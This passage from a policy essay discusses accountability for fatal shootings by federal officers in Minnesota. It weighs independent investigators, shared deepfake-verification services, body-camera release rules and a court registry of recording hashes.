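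Independent investigators are the usual answer when a government can't credibly investigate itself. Minnesota's bureau was skilled and independent of the officers' employers, but its investigation stalled because it had no power to obtain evidence. An investigator whom the accused agency can refuse adds little to what newsrooms already do. Supporters of the administration also have reason to ask who checks Minnesota, where the county attorney-elect ran on a slogan about prosecuting ICE. Publishing the evidence with the charging decision, whichever way it goes, would at least let them test that decision.

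Shared verification services, in which many newsrooms send doubtful clips to one group of experts, help with only the second link. WITNESS runs such a service for journalists and fact-checkers, and its use of three separate teams on Netanyahu's café video is a good model. A local paper that faced an invented face labelled "Steve Grove" could have had an answer in a day. But pooling makes it more likely that newsrooms will all make the same mistake. If each newsroom's check passes 5% of forgeries, three newsrooms working independently will all pass the same forgery about one time in 8,000. If all three rely on one service with the same error rate, the chance is one in 20, and the public still sees three newspapers agreeing. Services should therefore publish how they reached each verdict and report their mistakes.

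The last proposal is to make agencies preserve and publish their own footage. Minnesota law already requires its police to release body-camera video within 14 days when an officer kills someone, unless the chief states in writing that this would harm the investigation. The law does not cover federal officers. A similar federal rule would have made the official recordings of both shootings public within weeks. There are fair objections, since footage can identify witnesses and influence what they later remember, but most justify only blurring or a short delay, and none justifies waiting ten months.

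Publication alone doesn't show that the footage is complete, and the Armstrong picture shows why that matters. Some cameras already sign photographs, which is part of the solution. A body camera could compute a hash of each recording at the end of a shift and send it to a court's registry. The hash reveals nothing about the recording's content, so an agency could not object on grounds of secrecy or privacy. When the agency released the video, anyone could check it against the registered hash. An agency that claimed to have no recording would have to explain the entry in the registry. If an officer had switched the camera off, there would be a gap with a recorded time.

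The scheme would not address staged scenes, and the registry could not force an agency to hand anything over. Minnesota's investigators would still be waiting for the phones, but they would know which recordings to ask a judge for.
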